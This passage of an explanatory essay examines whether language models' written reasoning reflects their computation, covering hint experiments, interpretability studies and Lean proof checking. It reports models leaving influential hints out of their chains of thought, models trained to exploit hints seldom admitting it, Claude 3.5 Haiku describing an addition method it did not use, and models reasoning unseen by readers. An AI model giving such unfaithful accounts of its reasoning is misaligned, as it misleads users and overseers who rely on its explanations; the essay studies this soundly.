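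A low advantage does not mean that a step is unnecessary. If the model was almost certain to write a step anyway, adding it hardly changes the probability of success, even if the model could not solve the problem without it. Du and colleagues overlook something similar when they interpret another result. Turning on Qwen3-1.7B's "thinking" mode, in which it writes much longer chains, raised the proportion of responses that had a good chance of success from the first step onward from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to respond. But each of the 50 continuations includes a new chain of thought, so the model can be likely to succeed from the start and still need the chain to solve the problem, just as a competent person can be likely to get a long division right and still need to work it out on paper.

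Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability a model assigned to each possible answer after each step. Reasoning models from several families typically switched sharply from temporary guesses to one stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the chain ended. Later steps made no difference to the answer. Cutting chains off at that point shortened them by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

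This is good evidence that much of a chain can be unnecessary for the answer, but the steps before the change did matter. The later steps are not necessarily a pretence, because a person who checks a sum and finds no mistake also writes lines that don't change the answer.

### What readers infer from the text

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a chain of thought influence later ones. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solve 15 easy mathematics problems. For a chosen sentence in a chain, they deleted only one earlier sentence and had the model write the chosen sentence again. The models always picked the most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause a difference. If another language model judged that the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the deleted sentence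 counted as an influence.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question showed a chain of thought up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Exactly one of the four had influenced the target, and participants had to identify it. They also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. The most popular answer was right on 40% of questions, and was no more accurate on the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed. People did better with DeepSeek-R1's chains (38%) than with Qwen-3's (21%).

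One of the questions suggests why the task was so hard. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the length of a sprint, but the correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model wrote something like "So first, maybe I should find" instead of the target sentence.

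A reader who chooses the restatement has found the sentence that logically supports the target. But deleting it makes little difference, because the model can still read the length of a sprint in the original question. The remark about breaking things down adds no information, but it affects what the model writes next. The experiment therefore measures what prompts a sentence at a particular point, not what justifies it. The results are strong evidence that people cannot trace such influences by reading, but they do not show that the arithmetic was invalid or that the model ignored it. Levy and colleagues did not try the test on working written by people, and readers might do badly there too.

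Readers also use chains of thought to decide whether to believe an answer. Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were probably too hard for them, each with an answer from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Different groups of 25 people saw different explanations. The last column below was calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
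|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The full chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the chain | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains persuade people to accept answers, right or wrong. Their figures for the full chain don't really support this, since people accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. The chain seems to have helped slightly, though readers still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The groups were so small that several of these differences could be due to chance. The results for the one-sided argument fit the conclusion better. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted errors into chains and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

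### Planting a hint

In another experiment, the experimenter tries to influence the model's answer with a hint. The model first answers a multiple-choice question normally. Then it gets the same question with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

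In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models' written chains of thought acknowledged the hints that influenced their answers. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Young adds that when reinforcement learning trained models to exploit such hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

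Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The models switched to the suggested wrong answer 10,276 times, and the chain acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. It also varied widely with the kind of hint.

| Hint | Switches where the chain acknowledged it |
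|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% |
| A tag attached to the question gives this answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79% |

The sixth kind of hint put the wrong option first in the list and rarely caused a switch.

These percentages vary between experiments and between methods of judging acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. The figures above are based on one language model's judgements. A second method, which searched for key phrases and gave the unclear cases to a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 83% and raised Qwen3.5-27B's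 from 68% to 99%.

Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and an unsure model might change its answer after almost any change to the prompt. Models switched answers in only about 11% of cases with the hint about an earlier conversation, so accidental switches could be a noticeable share of these. In accidental switches, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint omits nothing that influenced the answer.

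Young also searched for relevant keywords in the chains and in the final answers. They appeared in about 88% of the chains but only 29% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked only for one of four options, so the models had little reason to discuss the hint in their answers. The gap still matters to people who don't see the chain.

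In many cases, then, a model wrote a plausible derivation for an answer that it would not have given without the hint. The derivation was at most part of the cause, so a convincing argument is not enough to show how the model reached its conclusion. This doesn't mean that the model cannot reason, since relying on a professor's opinion can be a reasonable induction. The fault lies in leaving that opinion out of the explanation. People also leave out what influenced their answers. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson to support the view that people's explanations after the fact may reveal little about how they decided.

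### Training on the wrong working

If a chain of thought helps because it contains valid steps, training a model on invalid steps should remove the benefit. This is hard to test in ordinary language, because people can read the same passage in several ways. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, where a program can check every step.

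They generated the working with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Each training example contained a maze, a log of the cells that A* had explored, and a correct path. For comparison, one model learned from mazes and paths without logs. Another learned from "swapped" examples, in which the maze and path belonged together but the log came from a different maze.

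The next table shows how the models did on 1,000 new mazes of each kind. The training mazes had no loops.

| Working in the training data | Mazes like those in training | Mazes with longer corridors | Caves with loops | Valid logs among solved mazes like those in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 0.1% | – |
| Correct logs | 80% | 54% | 0% | 98% |
| Swapped logs | 83% | 53% | 12% | 0% |

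Models trained on irrelevant logs, swapped in for the correct ones, did as well as models trained on correct logs. When the researchers trained models on a different kind of maze, with loops, those trained on swapped logs solved 89% of new mazes of that kind, compared with 56% for those trained on correct logs. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths then raised the score of the model trained on correct logs from 56% to 89%, but the share of its solved mazes with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%.

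The mazes were new to the model trained on swapped logs, so it had not memorised them. Its answer changed with the maze, as it should, so it must have worked out the path somehow. But the log that looked like its working did not record that process, at least not in a form that anybody could read as A*.

Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the training data matters more than meaning. Models trained on a mix of correct and swapped logs did worse than models trained on only correct or only swapped logs. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the extra text acts as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, and it need not mean anything to a person.

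The experiment shows that text can help without being valid working, but it is weaker evidence about whether this is true of the chains that large models write. The mazes are one narrow task, and the models had not been trained on human language. A large model has already learned to use words in their ordinary senses, so it may use them that way in its chains. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results, though, when they trained Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on the same kinds of data. The model trained on correct logs had also learned to imitate A* very well on familiar mazes, since it reached a figure of 98% even though one illegal operation anywhere made a log invalid. In a separate test with problems longer than those in training, the figure fell to about half.

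Kambhampati and colleagues' objection to the word "aha" also goes too far. They argue that a person says "aha" after a change of mind, whereas a model that writes it differs afterwards only in having one more token to read. But what a model has just written can matter a great deal. In Du and colleagues' geometry problem, the remark about point A came just where the chain began to uncover the mistake, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply, so the ordinary meaning of the words was a good guide to what happened. Kambhampati and colleagues allow that some passages can be read this way, but say that this may be accidental and recommend that users check the solution itself instead of judging it by the text. The earlier remark about the problem setup supports that advice, since it read just as well and had no effect.

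### Why writing steps down helps

There is a mathematical reason to expect that writing intermediate steps helps a language model compute its answer. Most language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations at once, but the number of layers limits how many calculations the network can do one after another. Some tasks need a long series of steps, each using the result of the last. An example is to start with 5 and repeatedly square the number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The sequence begins 5, 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 12. With enough repetitions, a transformer that must answer at once will run out of layers. If it writes each number down, it can read the number back and use all its layers again for the next one.

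*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that the computational power a transformer gains from writing out steps depends on how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| In proportion to log n | At most slightly more |
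| In proportion to n | Also any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading of the input |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |

The proofs use slightly idealised transformers, and the claim that the extra steps add power relies on standard conjectures about which problems are hard.

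Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that with T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained small transformers on repeated squaring, on tracking a series of rearrangements of a few objects, and on working out the output of a circuit. The models needed only a few layers to solve these tasks when they wrote out steps, but otherwise needed many layers or failed. Addition with remainders can be done in parallel, and a shallow transformer could do it without written steps.

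These theorems show what a transformer could do with the right parameters, not how a particular trained model uses its text. The text need not be readable, but it must carry the intermediate results in some code. Identical filler symbols give a transformer more room for parallel calculation, but they cannot pass the result of one step to the next. Transformers can also do such computations without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes results on "looped" transformers, which feed their internal states back through the same layers instead. With the same number of repetitions, they can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can.

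For *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without a written chain of thought. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. That length of time has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

This helps to explain why some experiments find that chains matter and others do not. A model that can answer a short question without writing any text can also write text that has little to do with its answer. Many of the multiple-choice questions in the hint experiments may be easy enough to answer without a chain. On a problem that would take a person hours, a model that succeeds only with a chain has probably used it. Du and colleagues found that chains for hard competition problems almost always contained at least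 one step that noticeably changed the odds, while chains for easy school problems often had none. They also cite Emmons and colleagues, who found that chains tend to be faithful when a model needs them to get the answer.

GPT-5.5's three minutes still allow quite a lot of reasoning that no reader would see. Redwood Research presents the figure as a lower bound on how much a model could work out without revealing it, and recommends that AI companies track it.

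### Chains that help but are hard to read

DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers, without first training it on worked solutions written by people. Its chains of thought mixed English and Chinese. To stop this in the released model, R1, the company added training on readable examples, which made the chains more human-like. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, this also made the answers less accurate, and nobody showed that the steps had become more valid.

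*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more as tasks get harder, but that restricting the chain of thought to only Latin or only Chinese script could improve performance by up to 110%. Mixing languages is therefore not an advantage in itself, and the script that works best for the model may not be one the user can read.

Kambhampati and colleagues also describe experiments by Bhambri and others in which smaller models were trained on different kinds of chains of thought, and people rated the same texts. R1's long, meandering chains produced the most accurate models, but people found them the hardest to follow. The texts people found clearest did not produce comparable accuracy. R1's chains may have been better training material partly because they were longer and contained more attempts at each problem, so being hard to follow may not have helped.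 Still, choosing the training material by how clear its reasoning seemed would have produced a less accurate model.

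## Studies of the computation inside models

Because a model's written steps may have little to do with its answer, researchers also study the computation itself. They can record and change every number in a model while it runs. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and each layer updates that vector using the vectors of other tokens. These vectors are the model's activations. In the downloadable models discussed below, each vector contains thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell what they mean just by looking at them.

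### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person might first work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital. If a probe can identify Texas from the model's activations, they contain that information, but this doesn't show that the model used it to reach the answer. The model may have learned to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", and the activations may reflect Texas only because Dallas and Texas often appear together. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode information that contributes little to what a network does.

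To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the answer. One method is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. A common way to find a suitable vector is to take the difference of two means:

v = μ₁ − μ₀.

Here μ₁ is the average activation for examples that have some property, and μ₀ is the average for examples that lack it. If activations had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), v would be (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). Adding v moves the activations towards the first group, and subtracting it moves them towards the second.

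Another method is ablation, which means disabling part of the model. If the answers get much worse, they depended on that part. Pfungst's blinders worked on the same principle, removing one source of information and leaving the rest unchanged. Ablation and the previous method both need controls, because a large enough disturbance will spoil almost any answer. Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of an unrelated vector or of disabling a different part.

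Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the activity representing Texas with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento", so its answer depended on an intermediate step about the state. They also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin that operated at the same time. A model can therefore infer an answer and recall it at once, and there may be no single answer to which of the two it is doing.

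### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model does simple sums. They trained a substitute network that uses 30 million "features" to imitate parts of the model. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They traced how the features influenced one another, then tested the most important links by changing activations in the original model.

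For 36 + 59, they found two paths working in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrived at a sum near 92.
- The other found the last digit. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and arrived at a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, but when the researchers traced how the model had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same parallel paths as before.

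The model added correctly and gave a human-like explanation that was a valid derivation of the answer, but it had not used the method it described. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to add "in its head" without such guidance. The mismatch therefore shows that the model's account of its method is unreliable, not that it cannot add.

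The contrast with people has limits. Lindsey and colleagues point out that many people have also memorised the sums of single digits, which the model's path for the last digit relies on. The model also gave its one-word answer before anyone asked for an explanation. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used that method to get the answer.

A later study may explain why the model could not describe its own method. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have a small set of internal representations they can report and use flexibly in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that Claude is less able to report representations outside this set. If the paths for addition are part of the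 automatic processing, the model may have as little access to them as people have to how they recognise a face.

The researchers also found good evidence that the model had not simply memorised the answer to 36 + 59. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in texts that contained no written sum. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. In a table of astronomical measurements, a period began at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, so it would end at minute 45.

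In the journal example, the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9. The same component was therefore doing the same arithmetic in very different settings.

### Validity and plausibility

Some models share people's belief bias, and Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for its source in the activations. They asked models to judge whether syllogisms were valid and, in a separate task, whether statements were true. For each task, they recorded the activations at the last token before the answer. They calculated the validity vector by taking the average for arguments the model judged valid and subtracting the average for those it judged invalid. They calculated the plausibility vector in the same way from statements the model judged true or false. They used the model's answers rather than the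 correct ones because they wanted to know how the model represented its judgements.

Steering with either vector changed the kind of judgement it was derived from. Steering against the model's original answer reversed nearly all of its judgements when applied in the later layers, but had almost no effect in the early layers.

The researchers then compared the directions of the two vectors using cosine similarity,

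cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where θ is the angle between vectors a and b. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity between validity and plausibility was 0.48 to 0.64, which corresponds to an angle of about 50 to 61 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are usually close to right angles.

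Two control tasks suggest that this overlap is specific. One used the same words as the syllogisms but was about whether one term was more general than another. The other was about whether instructions were harmful. Both tasks also had two possible answers, but their vectors had similarities of only −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity vector.

The overlap affected the models' judgements. In some of the later layers, adding the plausibility vector could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and subtracting it could do the reverse. The validity vector could likewise change judgements about whether a statement was true. Across 57 combinations of models and prompts, belief bias tended to be stronger when the vectors were more similar.

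Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activation in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it to the model's activations while the model judged syllogisms. In the next table, the content effect is how much more accurate a model was when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. A value of 0 means no bias, and 1 means belief completely determined the answers.

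| | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct | 81.6% | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct, with added vector | 82.2% | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 94.6% | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct | 86.5% | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct, with added vector | 96.7% | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-14B, chain of thought | 96.7% | 0.014 |

The added vector removed most of the bias in both models. However, Qwen2.5-32B made almost as many mistakes as before, though they depended less on whether the conclusion was believable. Chain of thought left slightly more bias in this model than the vector did, but raised its accuracy by 13 percentage points. Removing a human-like error from a model therefore does not necessarily make it better at logic. The improvement for Qwen3-14B looks much larger, but its two accuracy figures are both 96.70%, so one may be a copying error. The researchers also picked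 the layer where the vector worked best, so these results are a best case.

The overlap can't fully explain belief bias either, because it was about as large when models used a chain of thought, even though most of the bias disappeared. The vectors also come from the end of the computation, just before the model gives its verdict, so little can be learned from them about how it reached that verdict.

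These experiments also don't explain why the overlap exists. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that it comes from the training data, because most valid arguments that people write also have true premises. The data would then contain few valid arguments for false conclusions. This would fit Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that the bias can come from mostly believable text.

### Rules that apply to any words

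A general procedure should work whatever the content. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for one in Llama3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave it problems like this:

> lamp river lamp
> coat seven coat
> moss tin ...

Researchers tested a model on two rules for three-word sequences. Under the rule they called ABA, the third word repeats the first, so a sequence that starts with "moss" also ends with "moss". Under ABB, the third word repeats the second. The researchers chose the words at random so that the model could not rely on having seen them together, and it got 95% of the problems right. Psychologists have used rules like these to test whether seven-month-old babies can learn abstract patterns.

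Yang and colleagues traced the answers to three groups of attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another:

1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words in each complete example. At the second "lamp", they produce a signal that means roughly "same as the first word" and contains little information about lamps.
2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the signals from the complete examples to predict which role comes next.
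3. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that has this role in the unfinished example, which is "moss".

To test this account, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another. For example, a second prompt might begin "river lamp lamp" and end "tin moss ...". It follows the ABB rule, so its answer is also "moss". If the early heads only represented words, copying their activity from this prompt into the first should make little difference, because the third word of each complete example is the same in both. If they represent roles, the model should now treat the first prompt as following ABB and answer "tin", which is wrong for both original prompts. Copying the activity did shift the model's predictions in that direction.

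The team also disabled heads, starting with those that had the largest effects in the copying experiment, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled the least important heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same drop. Using the least important heads for comparison makes a large difference more likely, but the two experiments together are strong evidence that the model needs the heads with the largest effects for the task.

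The task is very simple, and the signals keep some information about the particular words, so they are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain some of the effects of content on models' reasoning. A follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), found that transformers trained from scratch on a task of this kind also developed symbol abstraction heads.

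### Who chases whom

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks. They started from the premise that a system can't draw the right inferences from "cats chase dogs" unless it distinguishes that sentence from "dogs chase cats". Adding up a vector for each word can't distinguish the two, because the sum is the same in any word order.

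One solution is to give each position, or role, a vector of its own and combine it with the vector of the word that fills it. The formula is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is the vector for a word, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and W and b rescale and shift the result. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Ignoring the verb, W and b, the two sentences come out as follows:

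| | Sum of word vectors | Sum of words combined with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (3, 4) | (2, 1) for the subject, (1, 3) for the object |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 4) | (1, 3) for the subject, (2, 1) for the object |

McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the activations of existing language models, which had not been built with this structure. They then replaced those activations with the formula's output and checked whether the models still gave the right answers. Their most detailed tests used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, computer code and three kinds of grammatical change. With suitable roles, accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal accuracy on all six tasks. A version of the formula that recorded which words were present but not their roles did worse.

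The researchers also edited single parts of the structure. The results below show how often the model then behaved as if its input had changed.

| Edit to the activations | Success |
|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so that the answer goes from −14 to −34 | 98% |
| Move an adjective from the object of a sentence to the subject | 98% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a computer program | 95% |
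| Average over all 31 kinds of edit | 90% |

Editing a model's internal representation of a premise is like changing the premise in a test question. If the model's response changes to match, that is good evidence that the answer depends on the premise.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model has a general way of combining words with roles or stores a separate code for every pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". They left some pairs out when they fitted the formula. If the codes for different pairs had nothing in common, the formula would predict the missing ones no better than chance. It predicted them much better than chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

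McCoy and colleagues chose the roles for each task themselves, and their formula describes how a model stores information, not how it computes with it. They compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how it grows. On syllogisms, GPT-OSS was right only 76% of the time, and the formula reproduced that accuracy. A model can therefore keep track of who did what to whom and still draw the wrong conclusion.

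McCoy and colleagues conclude that these networks approximate symbolic systems without matching them exactly. This is compatible with McCoy's earlier finding that GPT-4 decoded ciphers better when the message was likely text, because a model can have a general procedure that other influences sometimes interfere with.

### Mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model's competence should be judged by whether it has learned a robust strategy that works beyond particular cases. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that if a model matches human performance by a substantially different method, its method can't be general and its competence isn't genuine. On their view, it would be a mistake to conclude from the two paths for 36 + 59 that the model isn't really adding. Block made a similar point with his Martians.

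Millière and Rathkopf also give an example from outside arithmetic, which is grammar. Some linguists deny that language models have real grammatical competence because the models are statistical systems trained to predict words. In reply, Millière and Rathkopf point to growing evidence that models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences, even if they compute it differently from the way linguistic theories propose. If competence is defined as requiring a particular human mechanism, no result from a model could count as evidence of it.

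One argument for using human thought as the standard is that people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that human thought is a sensible place to start looking, but they deny that every feature of it is a requirement. They exclude the physical material from the requirements, because requiring a biological brain would settle the question without any investigation. They think the algorithm does matter, so they do not recommend judging models by their scores alone.

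A general method should give right answers across the whole range of a task, including cases unlike those in training, by the same procedure. By this standard, the evidence on Claude 3.5 Haiku is mixed. Its procedure for the last digit works in sums, references and tables, which is a real kind of generality. But combining that digit with a rough estimate, as described, may not extend to longer numbers. To pick out 95, the estimate has to be within 5 of the right answer, which allows an error of about 5 per cent. For 4,836 + 2,759, it would still have to be within 5 of 7,595, an error of less than 0.1 per cent. Carrying avoids this problem because it repeats one small step for each column.

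The model may have other ways of handling long sums, and it can write out the carrying. It is still reasonable to doubt whether its mental method works for long sums, because that doubt is about the range of cases the method covers. The same doubt would apply to a person who added that way.

McCoy and colleagues give another reason to test new cases. In an earlier experiment by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made errors when it appeared as the object. A network might represent familiar combinations in an orderly way but fail to do the same for new ones.

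Failures on new cases also need careful interpretation, because a network can contain a general method and fail to use it. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on small transformers that learned addition with remainders. The networks developed a general procedure, but memorised answers interfered with it until later training removed them. Until then, a test score would have underestimated what the networks had learned.

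### What these methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those explain only a small part of what the model was doing. These explanations also depend on a substitute network that imitates the original imperfectly. Anthropic says it took a few hours of work to understand the results for a prompt of only tens of words, while a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers.

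Finding a step and changing it is much better evidence than failing to find one, because the methods used to look for steps miss much of the computation. For example, when researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. Claude may well have made the answer up, but the method could also have missed the calculation.

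Researchers have found it difficult to fully explain how models work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now prioritises research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

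Anthropic made this change partly because reading a model's text may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can show that such a model uses a particular intermediate step, as they did with Texas, without a complete account of the model. To show that it never relies on a memorised answer, they would need an account much closer to complete.

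## Checked proofs and research results

A reader can find out whether a model's argument is valid by checking whether each step follows from the premises and the steps before it. In mathematics, a computer program can do this. The reader doesn't need to consider how human the argument sounds or find out how the model reached its conclusion, which is slow work.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Mathematicians' most popular checker is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains that Lean translates whatever he types into the basic axioms of mathematics and checks it at that level.

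The argument that all whales breathe air has a three-line proof:

1. Take any animal x, and suppose it is a whale.
2. All whales are mammals, so x is a mammal.
3. All mammals breathe air, so x breathes air.

In Lean, the statement and its proof look like this:

```
theorem whales_breathe_air {Animal : Type}
    {Whale Mammal BreathesAir : Animal → Prop}
    (h₁ : ∀ x, Whale x → Mammal x)
    (h₂ : ∀ x, Mammal x → BreathesAir x) :
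    ∀ x, Whale x → BreathesAir x := by
  intro x hw
  have hm := h₁ x hw
  exact h₂ x hm
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and the arrows in the premises and conclusion mean "implies". The premises are h₁ and h₂, and the conclusion is on the fifth line. The last three lines are the proof and match the three sentences above. The first introduces an animal x and the supposition hw that it is a whale. The second combines h₁ with hw to get hm, the fact that x is a mammal. The third combines h₂ with hm to get the conclusion.

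Lean treats each premise as a function. For example, h₁ takes an animal and a proof that it is a whale, and returns a proof that it is a mammal. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every function receives the right kind of input and that the final output proves the stated conclusion. Lean would reject any attempt to prove the invalid argument that whales must be mammals because whales and mammals both breathe air. Its premises can produce proofs that something breathes air, but no function turns such a proof into a proof that the thing is a mammal.

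The names are only labels, so Lean would accept the same three lines if someone replaced "BreathesAir" with "CanFly" throughout. Like Prover9, the program that judged translated syllogisms, Lean can't have belief bias. It also has no information about who wrote the proof, so a proof that sounds like a mathematician's is no more likely to be accepted.

Until recently, this kind of checking took too much work for most research. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), people needed about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days.

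### What can still go wrong

When Lean accepts a proof, it has verified the statement as written in the code, which may not be the statement people have in mind. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false and Lean would accept no proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If a misprint required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the theorem would be trivially true because no such n exists.

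An expert can spot mistakes like these in a two-line statement, but some statements are very long. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

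A Lean file may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily assume it did.

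Another risk is an added axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. If someone added the axiom that everything that breathes air is a mammal, the invalid argument about whales would pass. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so anyone who checks can easily find the added one.

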